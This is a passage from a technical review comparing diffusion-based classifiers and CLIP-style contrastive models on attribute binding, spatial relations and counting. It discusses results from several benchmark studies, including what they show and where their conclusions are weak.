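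Imagen's accuracy fell from 100% to 66% and 73% when the captions described only one of the objects, and its near-perfect score on shape and size fell to chance. Clark and Jaini noticed that in these tasks Imagen often wrongly chose the colour of the larger object. In the scene above, it preferred "a gray sphere" to "a yellow sphere", although the gray object is the cube. They suggest that at high noise levels the word "gray" helps the network fill in a large region of the picture, even though the caption attaches it to the wrong shape. This advantage disappears when the captions describe both objects, because each caption then includes both colours and the captions differ only in how they pair colours with shapes.

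If that explanation is right, "a gray sphere" can get a low denoising error partly because gray covers many pixels, so the score does not measure only whether the sphere is gray. The explanation also suggests that captions should describe every important object.

There is some evidence that the T5 text encoder helps Imagen with binding. Saharia and colleagues, Imagen's developers, found that replacing T5 with CLIP's text encoder made its pictures worse for prompts about specific colours and positions. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder and still reached 85% on shape and colour, so the text encoder cannot be the whole explanation. Clark and Jaini also point to cross-attention and suggest that a model without fully separate encoders might do better than CLIP even if it doesn't use diffusion.

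### Newer models on the same kind of scene

Jeong and colleagues repeated such tests. The table gives percentages for their three diffusion classifiers and two of their five contrastive models. Chance is again 50% on the control and binding tasks.

| Model | Colour (control) | Shape (control) | Colour pairs | Size pairs | Colour–shape | Shape–colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95 | 86 | 50 | 70 | 49 | 49 |
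| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 98 | 100 | 52 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 84 | 84 | 63 | 67 | 55 | 57 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 85 | 88 | 81 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 63 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 51 | 51 |

On colour pairs, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 81%, while the contrastive models all scored between 49% and 53%. It scored 85% on recognising a colour at all, so most of its errors on pairs could be failures to recognise the colours. On the two shape–colour tasks, no diffusion score reached 60%, which matches the weak binding Clark and Jaini found.

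Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the newest and largest of the three models, did worst, with 57% on colour pairs. But it also failed the controls, with 63% for colours and 59% for shapes, so the low score is not evidence that it cannot bind. It reached 98% on colour binding after Jeong and colleagues learned new weights for the noise levels from a small part of the data. Without the new weights, its score on this task varied between runs, reaching 59% to 63% in others.

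The scores on the size pairs may be misleading. The five contrastive models scored between 35% and 70% on a choice between two captions, where guessing gives 50%. A model that always prefers one wording can score well above or below 50% if that wording is correct more or less often than the other, so the 70% for CLIP ViT-L/14 may not reflect binding. Clark and Jaini measured 52% for the same model on their pairs of shape and size.

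The two studies also got different results for Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 scored 85% on shape and colour in Clark and Jaini's test, while version 1.5 scored 63% on colour pairs in Jeong and colleagues' test. Different timestep weighting explains only a little of this gap. When Jeong and colleagues applied Clark and Jaini's weighting, accuracy rose from 67% to 70% for version 1.5 but fell from 82% to 74% for version 2.0. The rest of the gap might come from the images or the number of noise draws. A difference of about 20 points between similar tests is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

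Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, found less evidence in favour of diffusion models. They rendered similar scenes with four shapes and eight colours, and compared CLIP, a Stable Diffusion classifier and ViLT, a model that processes words and image patches together in one network. When each image showed one object and the captions covered all 32 combinations of colour and shape, CLIP without further training chose the right caption for 87% of the main test images, and the diffusion classifier for 60%. This task doesn't require binding, because each image contains only one colour and one shape. The gap therefore shows how much worse the diffusion classifier was at plain recognition.

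In the two-object test, the models had to pick which of three labels, such as "yellow cube", described one of the objects. CLIP scored 70% and the diffusion classifier 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. This is largely a recognition task, since a typical wrong label, such as "brown sphere" for a scene without one, can be ruled out by its colour or shape. Pearson and colleagues then trained each model further on some combinations of colour and shape and tested it on others. On single objects, the diffusion classifier rose to 99% and overtook CLIP, which scored 91%. On two objects, CLIP stayed ahead of the diffusion classifier, 80% to 73%, and ViLT scored 99%. ViLT also did best in a harder version of the two-object test, which adds labels that combine the colour of one object with the shape of the other.

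ViLT does not predict noise, so these results fit Clark and Jaini's suggestion that letting words and image regions interact helps binding. Noise prediction is one way to get that interaction, but it may not be the best one.

### Photographs with exchanged attributes

Images of rendered shapes on a plain floor make binding easy to test, but they are unusual inputs for models trained on photographs. Jeong and colleagues also used three benchmarks that test attributes in more varied pictures. Each COLA set has two images and two captions, and the COLA figures below are text scores. Each item in SugarCrepe and the attribution part of ARO has one image and two captions.

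| Model | COLA (chance 25%) | SugarCrepe, attributes (chance 50%) | ARO, attribution (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38 | 66 | 61 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 44 | 75 | 63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 47 | 70 | 62 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 50 | 75 | 63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 43 | 67 | 56 |

Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a large advantage on coloured shapes, but its advantage is only six points on COLA and disappears on the other two benchmarks. The COLA figures look low only because each set requires two correct choices. If the two choices were independent, a text score of 50% would correspond to about 71% per choice, which is in the same range as the other columns.

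SugarCrepe's scores are probably slightly inflated because, as Pearson and colleagues point out, its correct captions are still statistically more likely than the incorrect ones in the training text.

Discffusion, the attention-based score, did better than the denoising error on two of these benchmarks. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, it scored 86% on SugarCrepe's attributes and 73% on ARO's attribution, higher than every contrastive model in the comparison. It scored only 44% on COLA. Attention may hold some information about attributes that the averaged denoising error loses, but the gain depends heavily on the benchmark, and part of it could again come from how likely the captions are.

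### When the other object's colour wins

A model that performs at chance on binding may score the two captions about equally, or it may systematically choose the wrong one about as often as the right one. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, found a test on which CLIP is systematically wrong. They put photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from red, yellow, purple, green and orange, with captions of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". CLIP was almost always right when the picture showed one object, but with two its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and in about 80% of cases it gave the colour of the other object.

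When a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP gives "purple lemon" a higher matching score than "yellow lemon". Yamada and colleagues attribute this to how much of the picture each caption covers. The word "lemon" accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour, because the two nearly always go together, but it doesn't account for the eggplant. "Purple" is strongly associated with eggplants, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does. They call this tendency concept association bias.

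If this explanation is right, CLIP should have no preference between the two colours when the lemon is red and the eggplant green, because the word "lemon" then accounts for neither colour. Yamada and colleagues tested this by generating fruit in unnatural colours, and CLIP chose between the two colours with almost equal frequency. The systematic error disappeared, but CLIP still did not connect the red to the lemon.

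They also compared models trained in different ways. BLIP and BLIP-2 each have a contrastive score and a matching score that processes image and text jointly through cross-attention. In both models, the matching score showed less of the bias than the contrastive score. OFA, which is trained only to predict the next text token, showed almost none. As with ViLT, it seems to matter whether a model can use the caption while processing the image.

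### ASOB-Bench on binding

In July 2026, Fathi and colleagues applied this test to Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which share a text encoder. The test is part of their benchmark ASOB-Bench, which also covers object size and background. The captions took the form "a red strawberry and another object". The test also covered five attributes other than colour, with scenes such as a *hot* coffee beside a cold ice cream. For these, they generated pictures of single objects with DALL-E 3, removed the bad ones by hand, and used a program to combine the rest into scenes, so that the generator could not arrange the objects in ways that revealed the answer. There were 1,500 samples for natural colours, 669 for unnatural colours and 600 for each of the other attributes.

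For every scene there are two rates to record. One is the accuracy, which is how often the model gives the queried object its own attribute. The other is the misbinding rate, which is how often it gives that object the attribute of its neighbour. The misbinding index, taken over from Yamada and colleagues, combines them:

index = (misbinding rate − accuracy + 1) / 2

The score is 0 for a model that always binds correctly and 1 for one that always chooses the neighbour's attribute. With natural colours, OpenCLIP scores (0.867 − 0.112 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. The other columns below are percentages, and "Single" is the accuracy with only one object in the picture.

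| Attribute | Model | Single | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, natural | OpenCLIP | 95.8 | 11.2 | 86.7 | 0.88 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 77.6 | 21.2 | 64.0 | 0.71 |
| Colour, unnatural | OpenCLIP | 100 | 61.9 | 36.1 | 0.37 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 100 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 0.36 |
| Part of an object | OpenCLIP | 35.6 | 9.5 | 60.2 | 0.75 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 35.6 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 0.52 |
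| Material or texture | OpenCLIP | 64.4 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 0.59 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 36.6 | 7.9 | 15.6 | 0.54 |
| Shape | OpenCLIP | 98.0 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 0.62 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 81.2 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 0.45 |
| Size | OpenCLIP | 82.0 | 33.8 | 66.2 | 0.66 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 62.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0.47 |
| Temperature | OpenCLIP | 77.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.74 |
| | Diffusion classifier | 81.0 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 0.51 |

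With natural colours, the diffusion classifier predicted the other object's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. It predicted the correct colour only 21% of the time, about twice as often as OpenCLIP. Its index is lower than OpenCLIP's for every attribute.

Fathi and colleagues also claim that the lower index comes with higher accuracy in every category, which they take as proof of "genuinely fewer misbindings rather than weaker recognition". Their table contradicts this in two of the seven categories. For unnatural colours, the diffusion classifier and OpenCLIP are nearly tied, at 61.5% and 61.9%. For material, the diffusion classifier was right in 7.9% of scenes and OpenCLIP in 25.9%. Material is also the category where the diffusion classifier's recognition is weakest relative to the baseline, at 36.6% against 64.4% with a single object. The lower index for material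 does come from weaker recognition, because the diffusion classifier chose neither object's material in about three quarters of the scenes, which lowers both the misbinding rate and the accuracy.

The index is also easy to misread because random guessing gives the right attribute and the neighbour's attribute equally often, which scores 0.5. For shape, size and temperature, the accuracy and the misbinding rate add up to 100%, so every answer was one of the two attributes in the scene. The diffusion classifier was right 55%, 53% and 49% of the time in those categories. With 600 samples, random guessing would usually be right between 46% and 54% of the time, so only the shape result is distinguishable from chance. OpenCLIP was wrong in 62% to 74% of the same scenes. The diffusion classifier does better here mostly because it isn't strongly biased towards the wrong answer, which falls well short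 of binding attributes correctly.

Of the two colour results, the one for unnatural colours is the better guide to the robot's stacked cubes. Cubes have no typical colour, so a model cannot predict red from the word "cube" as it can from "strawberry". The two models are practically equal on unnatural colours.

The size of the bias also depends on the caption's wording. Fathi and colleagues tried twelve caption templates with natural fruit. The diffusion classifier's index ranged from 0.605 for "a {color} {fruit} in a complex scene" to 0.82 for a template that begins "a {fruit} colored {color}". They deliberately chose a template in the middle of this range. All twelve scores are above 0.5, so the bias appears with every template, but the spread of more than 0.2 is larger than the 0.16 difference between the two models.

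As a check on a different architecture, they repeated the colour test with Stable Diffusion 3 and got an index of 0.64, compared with 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 2. The lower index need not mean that the newer model binds better, because it was a weaker classifier throughout their tests and more random answers alone would move the index towards 0.5.

### Where the error and the attention fall

To find out why the diffusion classifier chooses the neighbour's colour, Fathi and colleagues located the denoising error in the picture. They ran a single denoising step with a given caption, decoded the result to pixels and mapped its difference from the original. For a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, they compared "an orange carrot", "a purple carrot" and "a green carrot", each followed by "and another object". Most of the error was on the eggplant with all three captions, but it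 moved to the carrot when the objects had unnatural colours.

This fits Yamada and colleagues' account of CLIP. "Carrot" already leads the network to predict orange, so adding "orange" helps little. "Purple" is wrong for the carrot but may lower the error in the eggplant's region. Suppose, with invented figures, that the carrot's region contributes 0.20 to the error under "an orange carrot" and 0.21 under "a purple carrot", while the eggplant's region contributes 0.30 and 0.26 respectively. The totals are 0.50 and 0.47, so the classifier picks the purple carrot.

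The maps alone do not establish this, however. A large error on the eggplant under every caption could also mean that the eggplant is harder to denoise, and the choice of caption depends on how the error changes between captions. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on the neighbouring object does not prove that the attribute was bound to it, so they ran the complete denoising process on a picture of a table and a round clock. With "a square table", square forms appeared on the clock while the table stayed about the same. Without any shape word, the clock did not change. This is more direct evidence that an attribute can be bound to the wrong object, although it comes from a single scene.

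Fathi and colleagues also mapped the cross-attention for the word "carrot", averaged over the network's layers. With "an orange carrot" the attention fell on the carrot, and with "a purple carrot" it moved to the eggplant. Attention followed colour in much the same way when the colours were unnatural, and they conclude that this routing is built into the attention mechanism. But in the unnatural scenes the classifier was right almost twice as often as it misbound, so attention that follows colour cannot by itself determine which caption the classifier chooses.

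Finally, Fathi and colleagues divided the error in the queried object's region by the error in its neighbour's at each noise level. On natural images this ratio dropped below 1 from about timestep 600, for correct and incorrect captions alike, and fell further towards timestep 800. With unnatural colours it rose above 1. They interpret the drop as misbinding that gets worse with noise, and observe that it is worst in the range that Jeong and colleagues had found useful for attributes. This resembles Clark and Jaini's guess that in Imagen the colour of a large region mattered most when the noise was heavy.

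The ratio is below 1 even for the correct caption, so it is at best an indirect sign of misbinding. All of the diffusion classifier's attribute results in the table come from timesteps 800 to 999, and the ratio raises the possibility that a classifier averaging over every noise level would misbind less often than the 64% measured for natural colours. The case for restricting the range was already weak. When Jeong and colleagues limited Stable Diffusion 3 medium to the noisier half of the timesteps, its accuracy on CLEVR binding fell from 63% to 59%.

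## Spatial relations

A spatial relation describes where one object is relative to another. A model can match every colour to the right object and still get these relations wrong.

The benchmarks test eight relations, which form four pairs of opposites. Left, right, above and below compare positions in the flat image, so a dog is left of a tree if it is nearer the left edge. In front and behind concern depth, which a single image shows only indirectly, for example when one object hides part of another. On and under usually imply contact or support as well as vertical position, so a cube held just over another cube is above it but not on it.

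If the caption "the dog is left of the tree" is true, swapping the nouns or replacing "left" with "right" makes it false, but doing both gives another true caption. A model therefore has to use noun order and the relation word together. Fathi and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers favour objects named early in the caption, which is a particular problem when captions differ only in noun order.

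Left and right also depend on the viewpoint. If a person faces the camera with a ball beside her left hand, the ball is on the right side of the image. "The ball is left of the woman" is true from her viewpoint but false from the viewer's. People use both conventions, so the captions that models learn from probably do too. A cube has no front, so only the camera's viewpoint matters for cubes. But moving the camera to the opposite side of the table still changes which cube is on the left, though not which one is on top.

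### Position in the 2023 tests

Clark and Jaini included position in their tests on rendered pairs of objects. In one task, the model saw an image of a small yellow sphere with a large gray cube to its right and had to choose between the captions "On the right is a gray object" and "On the right is a yellow object". This is easier than judging most relations between objects, because the model only has to know what is in one half of the picture.

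In the binding tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP stayed at or near chance on every task involving position. Imagen did better only when the captions described both objects, and then reached at most 74%. It matched shapes to colours perfectly on the same kind of scene, so its lower scores on position reflect difficulty with position itself.

Clark and Jaini's timestep weighting does not seem to explain Stable Diffusion's failure. Jeong and colleagues later tested version 1.5 on a similar spatial task with rendered shapes, and it scored 50% with equal weights and 48% with Clark and Jaini's.

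### Fourteen position tasks

Jeong and colleagues' 2025 comparison has 14 position tasks from six benchmarks. Some give the model one image and several captions:

- What'sUp A has photographs of a household object on, under, left of or right of a piece of furniture. What'sUp B shows one small object in front of, behind, left of or right of another. Each image has four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing gives 25%.
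- COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, which are also part of What'sUp, use existing photographs with two opposite captions, so guessing gives 50%. One version of each asks where a single object is in the picture, as in "a dog on the left side of the image", and the other asks about two objects.
- SPEC uses synthetic scenes with realistic backgrounds. Its relative task offers left, right, above and below, so guessing gives 25%. Its absolute task asks in which of nine regions of the picture an object is, so guessing gives 11%.
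- The CLEVR spatial task uses rendered shapes and two captions, so guessing gives 50%.

Each example in the other three benchmarks has two images and two captions, and Jeong and colleagues report the text score, on which random guessing gets 25%. VisMin's relation task uses pairs of nearly identical images that differ in arrangement, for example with two objects swapped. EQBench's location task is similar but uses rendered scenes. MMVP consists of images that CLIP tends to confuse, and three of its categories (spatial, orientation and camera perspective) count as position.

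Some of these tests are very small. Every EQBench score is a multiple of 5%, which implies about 20 sets per task, and the MMVP scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which implies about 15. A single set therefore changes the score by five to seven percentage points. On EQBench's location task, the three Stable Diffusion models apparently passed three, three and one of the 20 sets, which is weak evidence that any one model is better.

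The table gives the results in percent. The contrastive column shows the lowest and highest scores of the five CLIP and OpenCLIP models. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

| Task | Chance | Contrastive | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp A | 25 | 26–34 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| What'sUp B | 25 | 24–31 | 27 | 28 | 37 | 29 |
| COCO-spatial, one object | 50 | 44–49 | 48 | 42 | 54 | 47 |
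| COCO-spatial, two objects | 50 | 45–53 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 55 |
| GQA-spatial, one object | 50 | 46–48 | 49 | 49 | 54 | 52 |
| GQA-spatial, two objects | 50 | 47–55 | 47 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| SPEC, absolute | 11 | 12–14 | 15 | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| SPEC, relative | 25 | 28–30 | 30 | 29 | 43 | 35 |
| CLEVR, spatial | 50 | 50–54 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 57 |
| VisMin, relation | 25 | 8–9 | 19 | 13 | 44 | 24 |
| EQBench, location | 25 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
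| MMVP, spatial | 25 | 7–20 | 27 | 33 | 47 | 27 |
| MMVP, orientation | 25 | 0–33 | 7 | 13 | 33 | 20 |
| MMVP, perspective | 25 | 13–40 | 53 | 60 | 47 | 33 |

### Better than CLIP, often close to guessing

Stable Diffusion 3 medium did better than all five contrastive models on 12 of the 14 tasks. It tied with the best of them on MMVP's orientation category and scored below some of them on What'sUp A. Jeong and colleagues conclude from results like these that diffusion classifiers "excel in spatial position tasks".

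That seems too generous, because the contrastive models are a very weak baseline. Guessing would score about 33% averaged over the 14 tasks. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 averages 32%, the two older Stable Diffusion models 33% and 34%, and FLUX 34%. Only Stable Diffusion 3 medium, at 42%, is clearly above guessing, so the advantage is specific to that model and doesn't extend to diffusion classifiers in general.

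The gap is largest on VisMin. Contrastive models score 8% to 9% there, far below the 25% for guessing, as one would expect if they prefer the same caption whichever image they get. Stable Diffusion 3 medium passed 44% of the sets. It would have chosen the right caption for about 66% of the images if its two choices in each set were independent, or 72% if it always got exactly one right in the sets it failed.

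The 43% on SPEC's relative task is harder to interpret. A model that detected only that two objects were arranged vertically, and not which was on top, could rule out "left" and "right" and score 50% by guessing between "above" and "below". A score of 43% is therefore no evidence that the model can tell which object is on top. Jeong and colleagues show a few errors of this kind, such as choosing "a laptop above a sports ball" when the laptop was below the ball. VisMin is better evidence of some understanding of direction, because a model that detects only the axis cannot pass a set in which the two objects have swapped places.

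On the tasks with two captions, Stable Diffusion 3 medium scored between 54% and 59%, which is better than most of the contrastive models but still means at least four in ten images were wrong. Scores vary a little between runs. In another run, the model scored 62% instead of 59% on CLEVR and 40% instead of 37% on What'sUp B.

The 28% on What'sUp A matters most for the cubes, because that task includes "on" and "under" and uses real photographs. One of the CLIP models reached 34%, and no model was far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell "on" from "held just above", because the task contrasts "on" only with "under", "left" and "right". The network still appears to have learned something about position, as Stable Diffusion 3 medium chose the right caption for 89% of the correct position images that it had generated itself. Learning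 new timestep weights also raised its What'sUp A score to 42%.

Attention scores did better than the denoising error on a few of these tasks, though, as with attributes, the gain depended heavily on the benchmark. With Discffusion, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 70% on the CLEVR spatial task, against 49% for the denoising error, and 69% on COCO-spatial with one object, against 48%. But it scored only 7% on VisMin. With Stable Diffusion 3 medium, Discffusion made no difference on CLEVR and lowered the SPEC relative score from 43% to 32%.

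### Why the newer model might lead

Stable Diffusion 3 medium differs from version 2.0 in many ways, so comparing the complete models cannot show which differences matter. The newer model adds T5 to its CLIP-type text encoders and replaces the convolutional network with a transformer that processes text and image together. It also works on images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 512 × 512, has more parameters, and was trained differently.

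FLUX provides a partial check, because it also uses T5 and a transformer. If these were enough, FLUX should match Stable Diffusion 3 medium, but it scored 24% on VisMin and 35% on SPEC's relative task, and it did not beat Stable Diffusion 3 medium on any of the 14 tasks. The FLUX model is distilled, meaning that it was trained to imitate another model so that it can generate images in fewer steps, and Jeong and colleagues think this harms its ability to match captions. They compared Stable Diffusion 3 with a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and wrote that the distilled model did much worse, but their table, as labelled, shows it ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons. Either the labels or the conclusion must be wrong, so it is unclear how much distillation explains.

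Jeong and colleagues also tested the effect of resolution on position images that the models had generated. A larger input raised Stable Diffusion 3 medium's accuracy from 71% to 94% on its own 113 images, but lowered it from 53% to 45% on 19 images from version 2.0, a difference of one or two images. Resolution clearly matters for the model's own images, but this doesn't show that it explains the lead on VisMin or SPEC, where they report results only for the larger input.

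The text encoder is the easiest of these factors to isolate in a small experiment. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to draw two shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The prompts covered three shapes, two colours and eight relations. The researchers compared three ways of encoding the prompt:

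- T5, which gives each word a vector that also depends on the rest of the sentence;
- a fixed random vector for each word, plus information about its place in the sentence;
- the same random vectors without that information.

The networks with T5 and with ordered random vectors both learned the relations to high accuracy. Without word order, accuracy was much lower, because "red A on top of blue B" and "blue B on top of red A" then give the network the same set of vectors. So a network can learn relations without a pretrained text encoder, although the networks with T5 learned faster. Both successful networks learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and finally spatial relations.

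Wang and colleagues also examined how the networks did it. In the version with random vectors, one attention head (a unit that passes information from words to positions in the image) read the relation word and marked where the first object should go. For "above", it marked the top of the picture most strongly. This head was active from the first step of generation, when the image is still pure noise. Another head, active later, connected each object to the word for its shape. When the researchers stopped the relation head from reading relation words, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect.

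The early activity of the relation head suggests that heavy noise levels may matter for matching relations too. This fits a result from Jeong and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion 3 medium with Clark and Jaini's weighting, which nearly ignores heavy noise. Accuracy fell from 62% to 51% on the CLEVR spatial task and from 40% to 29% on What'sUp B. The link is tentative because Wang and colleagues studied a tiny network that generates images, while Jeong and colleagues used a large one as a classifier.

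The network with T5 instead read the relation and the object together from a single word's vector, because T5 had already combined the information from the sentence. This made it fragile, and its accuracy collapsed when the prompt contained one extra filler word. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may be the main bottleneck for spatial relations in real models. But their experiment doesn't compare T5 with the CLIP encoders of the older Stable Diffusion models, so it cannot explain the newer model's lead. A more direct test would be to replace the text encoder in a large model, retrain the model, and measure its matching scores again.

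### Relations in generated pictures

The diffusion classifier uses the same noise predictions that generate images, so a model that usually draws a relation wrongly is unlikely to reliably give the right caption a lower error. Jeong and colleagues asked three people to check images generated from prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Out of 400 position images per model, all three people accepted 6 from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19 from version 2.0 and 113 from version 3 medium. Version 3 medium was also the best of the three at matching relations.

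Other measurements also show that position is unusually hard. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets position right in 7% of images and colour in 85%. In the same paper, FLUX.1-dev got between 55% and 68% of images right when used with two methods for improving spatial relations, depending on the relation and the method.

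Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, a later model, still gets most spatial relations wrong. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that it succeeds on 23% of position prompts in a single attempt, compared with 78% of prompts that only ask for two objects. With 32 attempts per prompt, it gets at least one right for 76 of the 100 position prompts. After further training by reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 96% of position prompts in a single attempt, and it solved all 24 that the original model had failed every time. The original model matched the retrained one on colours with the best of five attempts, but on position it fell short even with 32.

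Training can therefore improve how these networks handle position. But the reinforcement learning rewarded finished pictures and did not require more accurate noise predictions for existing photographs, so its gains may not carry over to matching scores.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, looked for the cause in the training data. They rendered scenes with a brown sphere and a second sphere placed around it in one of ten angular ranges. Each range was 18 degrees wide and separated from the next by an 18-degree gap, which avoids the ambiguity of words like "left". The networks had about 90 million parameters and no text encoder. They received each relation as a simple code, so their errors could not come from misunderstanding language. A separately trained classifier judged whether the generated pictures were correct.

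The networks could learn relations in isolation. When they had only the angle to learn, they were right more than 90% of the time. This held for training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 images, and even when some angles were much rarer than others. Adding spheres as distractors lowered accuracy when there were only 10,000 training images.

The researchers then let the second sphere take ten colours, which gives 100 combinations of colour and angle. They left 10, 30, 50 or 80 of these combinations out of training, but every colour and every angle still appeared in other combinations. The networks still did well on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy on unseen ones fell as more combinations were left out. More training images helped but did not solve the problem. The same happened in parallel tests of colour binding and counting, though accuracy fell most on spatial relations.

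The networks confused purple with similar colours such as red and blue, and their counts were usually off by one, but their errors in angle were scattered, with no clear tendency towards neighbouring angles. This suggests that the networks had learned what particular combinations look like, rather than learning angle as a separate property that they could apply to any colour.

The exact rate of decline may not apply to Stable Diffusion, because these networks are small and were trained only on rendered scenes, and the combined test also counts a wrong colour as an error. The result still matters for instructions that describe unusual arrangements, because a model may be trained on many red cubes and many things on top of blue cubes without learning to denoise a red cube on a blue one any better when the caption describes it.

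To see whether more examples help a large model, the same researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 medium on about 1,500 images and captions from SPEC. Its accuracy at generating spatial relations kept improving during training, while its counting accuracy got worse. However, they tested it on the training prompts, so the improvement does not show that the model could place objects correctly in new combinations.

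## Counting

A counting test shows a model a picture of three birds, for example, and asks whether "three birds" or "four birds" fits it better. Both captions name the same object, so recognising birds doesn't help, and there is no second object whose colour or position the model could confuse with the first one's. If the test has two images, they may differ only in one small region, where one picture has a bird and the other has sky. (A picture of four birds does also contain three birds, so these tests rely on the convention that a caption counts everything in view.)

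Most counting tests also do not depend on word order, so even a model that treats captions as bags of words can pass them. Contrastive models are therefore at less of a disadvantage on these tests than on tests of binding and position.

### Scores on four benchmarks

The 2025 comparison by Jeong and colleagues has four counting tasks. SPEC gives the model one image and several captions, apparently nine, that differ only in the number. Guessing would then score 11%, close to the study's weakest scores. The figures for VisMin, EQBench and MMVP are again text scores, and EQBench and MMVP have as few sets for counting as for position.

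The table gives the results in percent. The CLIP column shows the lowest and highest scores of the three original CLIP models.

| Task | Chance | CLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC, count | about 11 | 25–30 | 42 | 47 | 20 | 23 | 18 |
| VisMin, counting | 25 | 31–37 | 65 | 65 | 36 | 39 | 26 |
| EQBench, counting | 25 | 25–35 | 40 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
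| MMVP, quantity | 25 | 0–13 | 40 | 60 | 33 | 13 | 13 |

The diffusion models lose most clearly on SPEC, where they score 18% to 23%, compared with 42% and 47% for the two OpenCLIP models. Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the best model on position, is the worst of the three diffusion models on every counting task except MMVP, where it ties with version 2.0.

The study reports two different sets of VisMin scores for the three Stable Diffusion models. The figures above come from its main VisMin table. A second table, which compares the models with FLUX, gives 33%, 13% and 13%. These are exactly the models' MMVP scores, so someone probably copied the wrong column. FLUX scored between 5% and 17% on the four tasks.

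The advantage of contrastive models over diffusion models in counting comes mostly from the two OpenCLIP models, which are larger than the three original CLIP models and were trained on different data. The original CLIP models do only a little better than the diffusion models on SPEC, about the same on VisMin, and worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MMVP.

Changing the scoring method doesn't close the gap. Discffusion, the attention-based score, did not beat the denoising error on any of the four tasks. Clark and Jaini's weighting, which nearly ignores heavy noise, lowered all three diffusion models to 11% or 12% on SPEC, so the little information the models capture about number seems to come from the heavier noise levels. Learning new timestep weights raised Stable Diffusion 3 medium by only 5 points on SPEC, compared with 35 on colour binding.

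### Their own images, and the resolution test

The diffusion models count better on images they generated themselves than on one another's. The test captions offer the numbers one to four, so guessing would score 25%. On their own correct images, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 medium chose the right number 76%, 95% and 91% of the time. On one another's images they scored 49% to 61%. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 85%, 93% and 97% on the same three sets, so a model can count objects in images it did not generate. The diffusion models also make mistakes on their own images, such as counting three birds as four.

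Jeong and colleagues ran their resolution test on counting images as well as position images. With 100 timesteps, Stable Diffusion 3 medium counted correctly in 96% of its own images at their native resolution, but in 58% after resizing. Accuracy fell more on counting than on any of the other five tasks, including position, and hardly changed on colours and single objects.

Since 96% of the set's 230 images is not a whole number, the two figures may come from slightly different sets of images. The drop is large either way, because the main results give 91% at native resolution with only 30 timesteps.

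The drop may have more to do with giving Stable Diffusion 3 medium an unfamiliar input size than with the loss of detail and merging of small objects from resizing. OpenCLIP reads its images at 224 × 224 pixels and still counts best, so three or four objects remain distinct at that size, at least for a network trained on images that small. Lost detail also doesn't explain the benchmark results, because Stable Diffusion 3 medium scored 5% to 26% on those with the larger input.

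Detail could also disappear in the autoencoder, which compresses the picture before the diffusion model receives it. Jeong and colleagues checked this in their 2026 study of training data, using pictures of one to ten spheres. A separately trained classifier still recognised the number of spheres almost perfectly after the pictures had passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0. Real photographs have smaller and more crowded objects, but the autoencoder is unlikely to explain counting errors for the numbers in most of these benchmarks.

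### Larger numbers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, tested a diffusion classifier on counts up to fifty. They pasted line drawings of rabbits at random places on a gray background and scored each image against fifty captions of the form "A photo of k rabbits". They evaluated every caption at 50 timesteps and then the best twenty at 200 each, for a total of about 6,500 runs of the network per image.

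The unmodified FLUX.1-dev could tell few rabbits from many but could not count them. Its answers clustered around 14 for pictures with few rabbits and around 30 for pictures with many. After further training on similar pictures with exact captions, its answers became more precise below ten but stayed poor above that. Because FLUX is distilled, the result may not hold for diffusion models in general.

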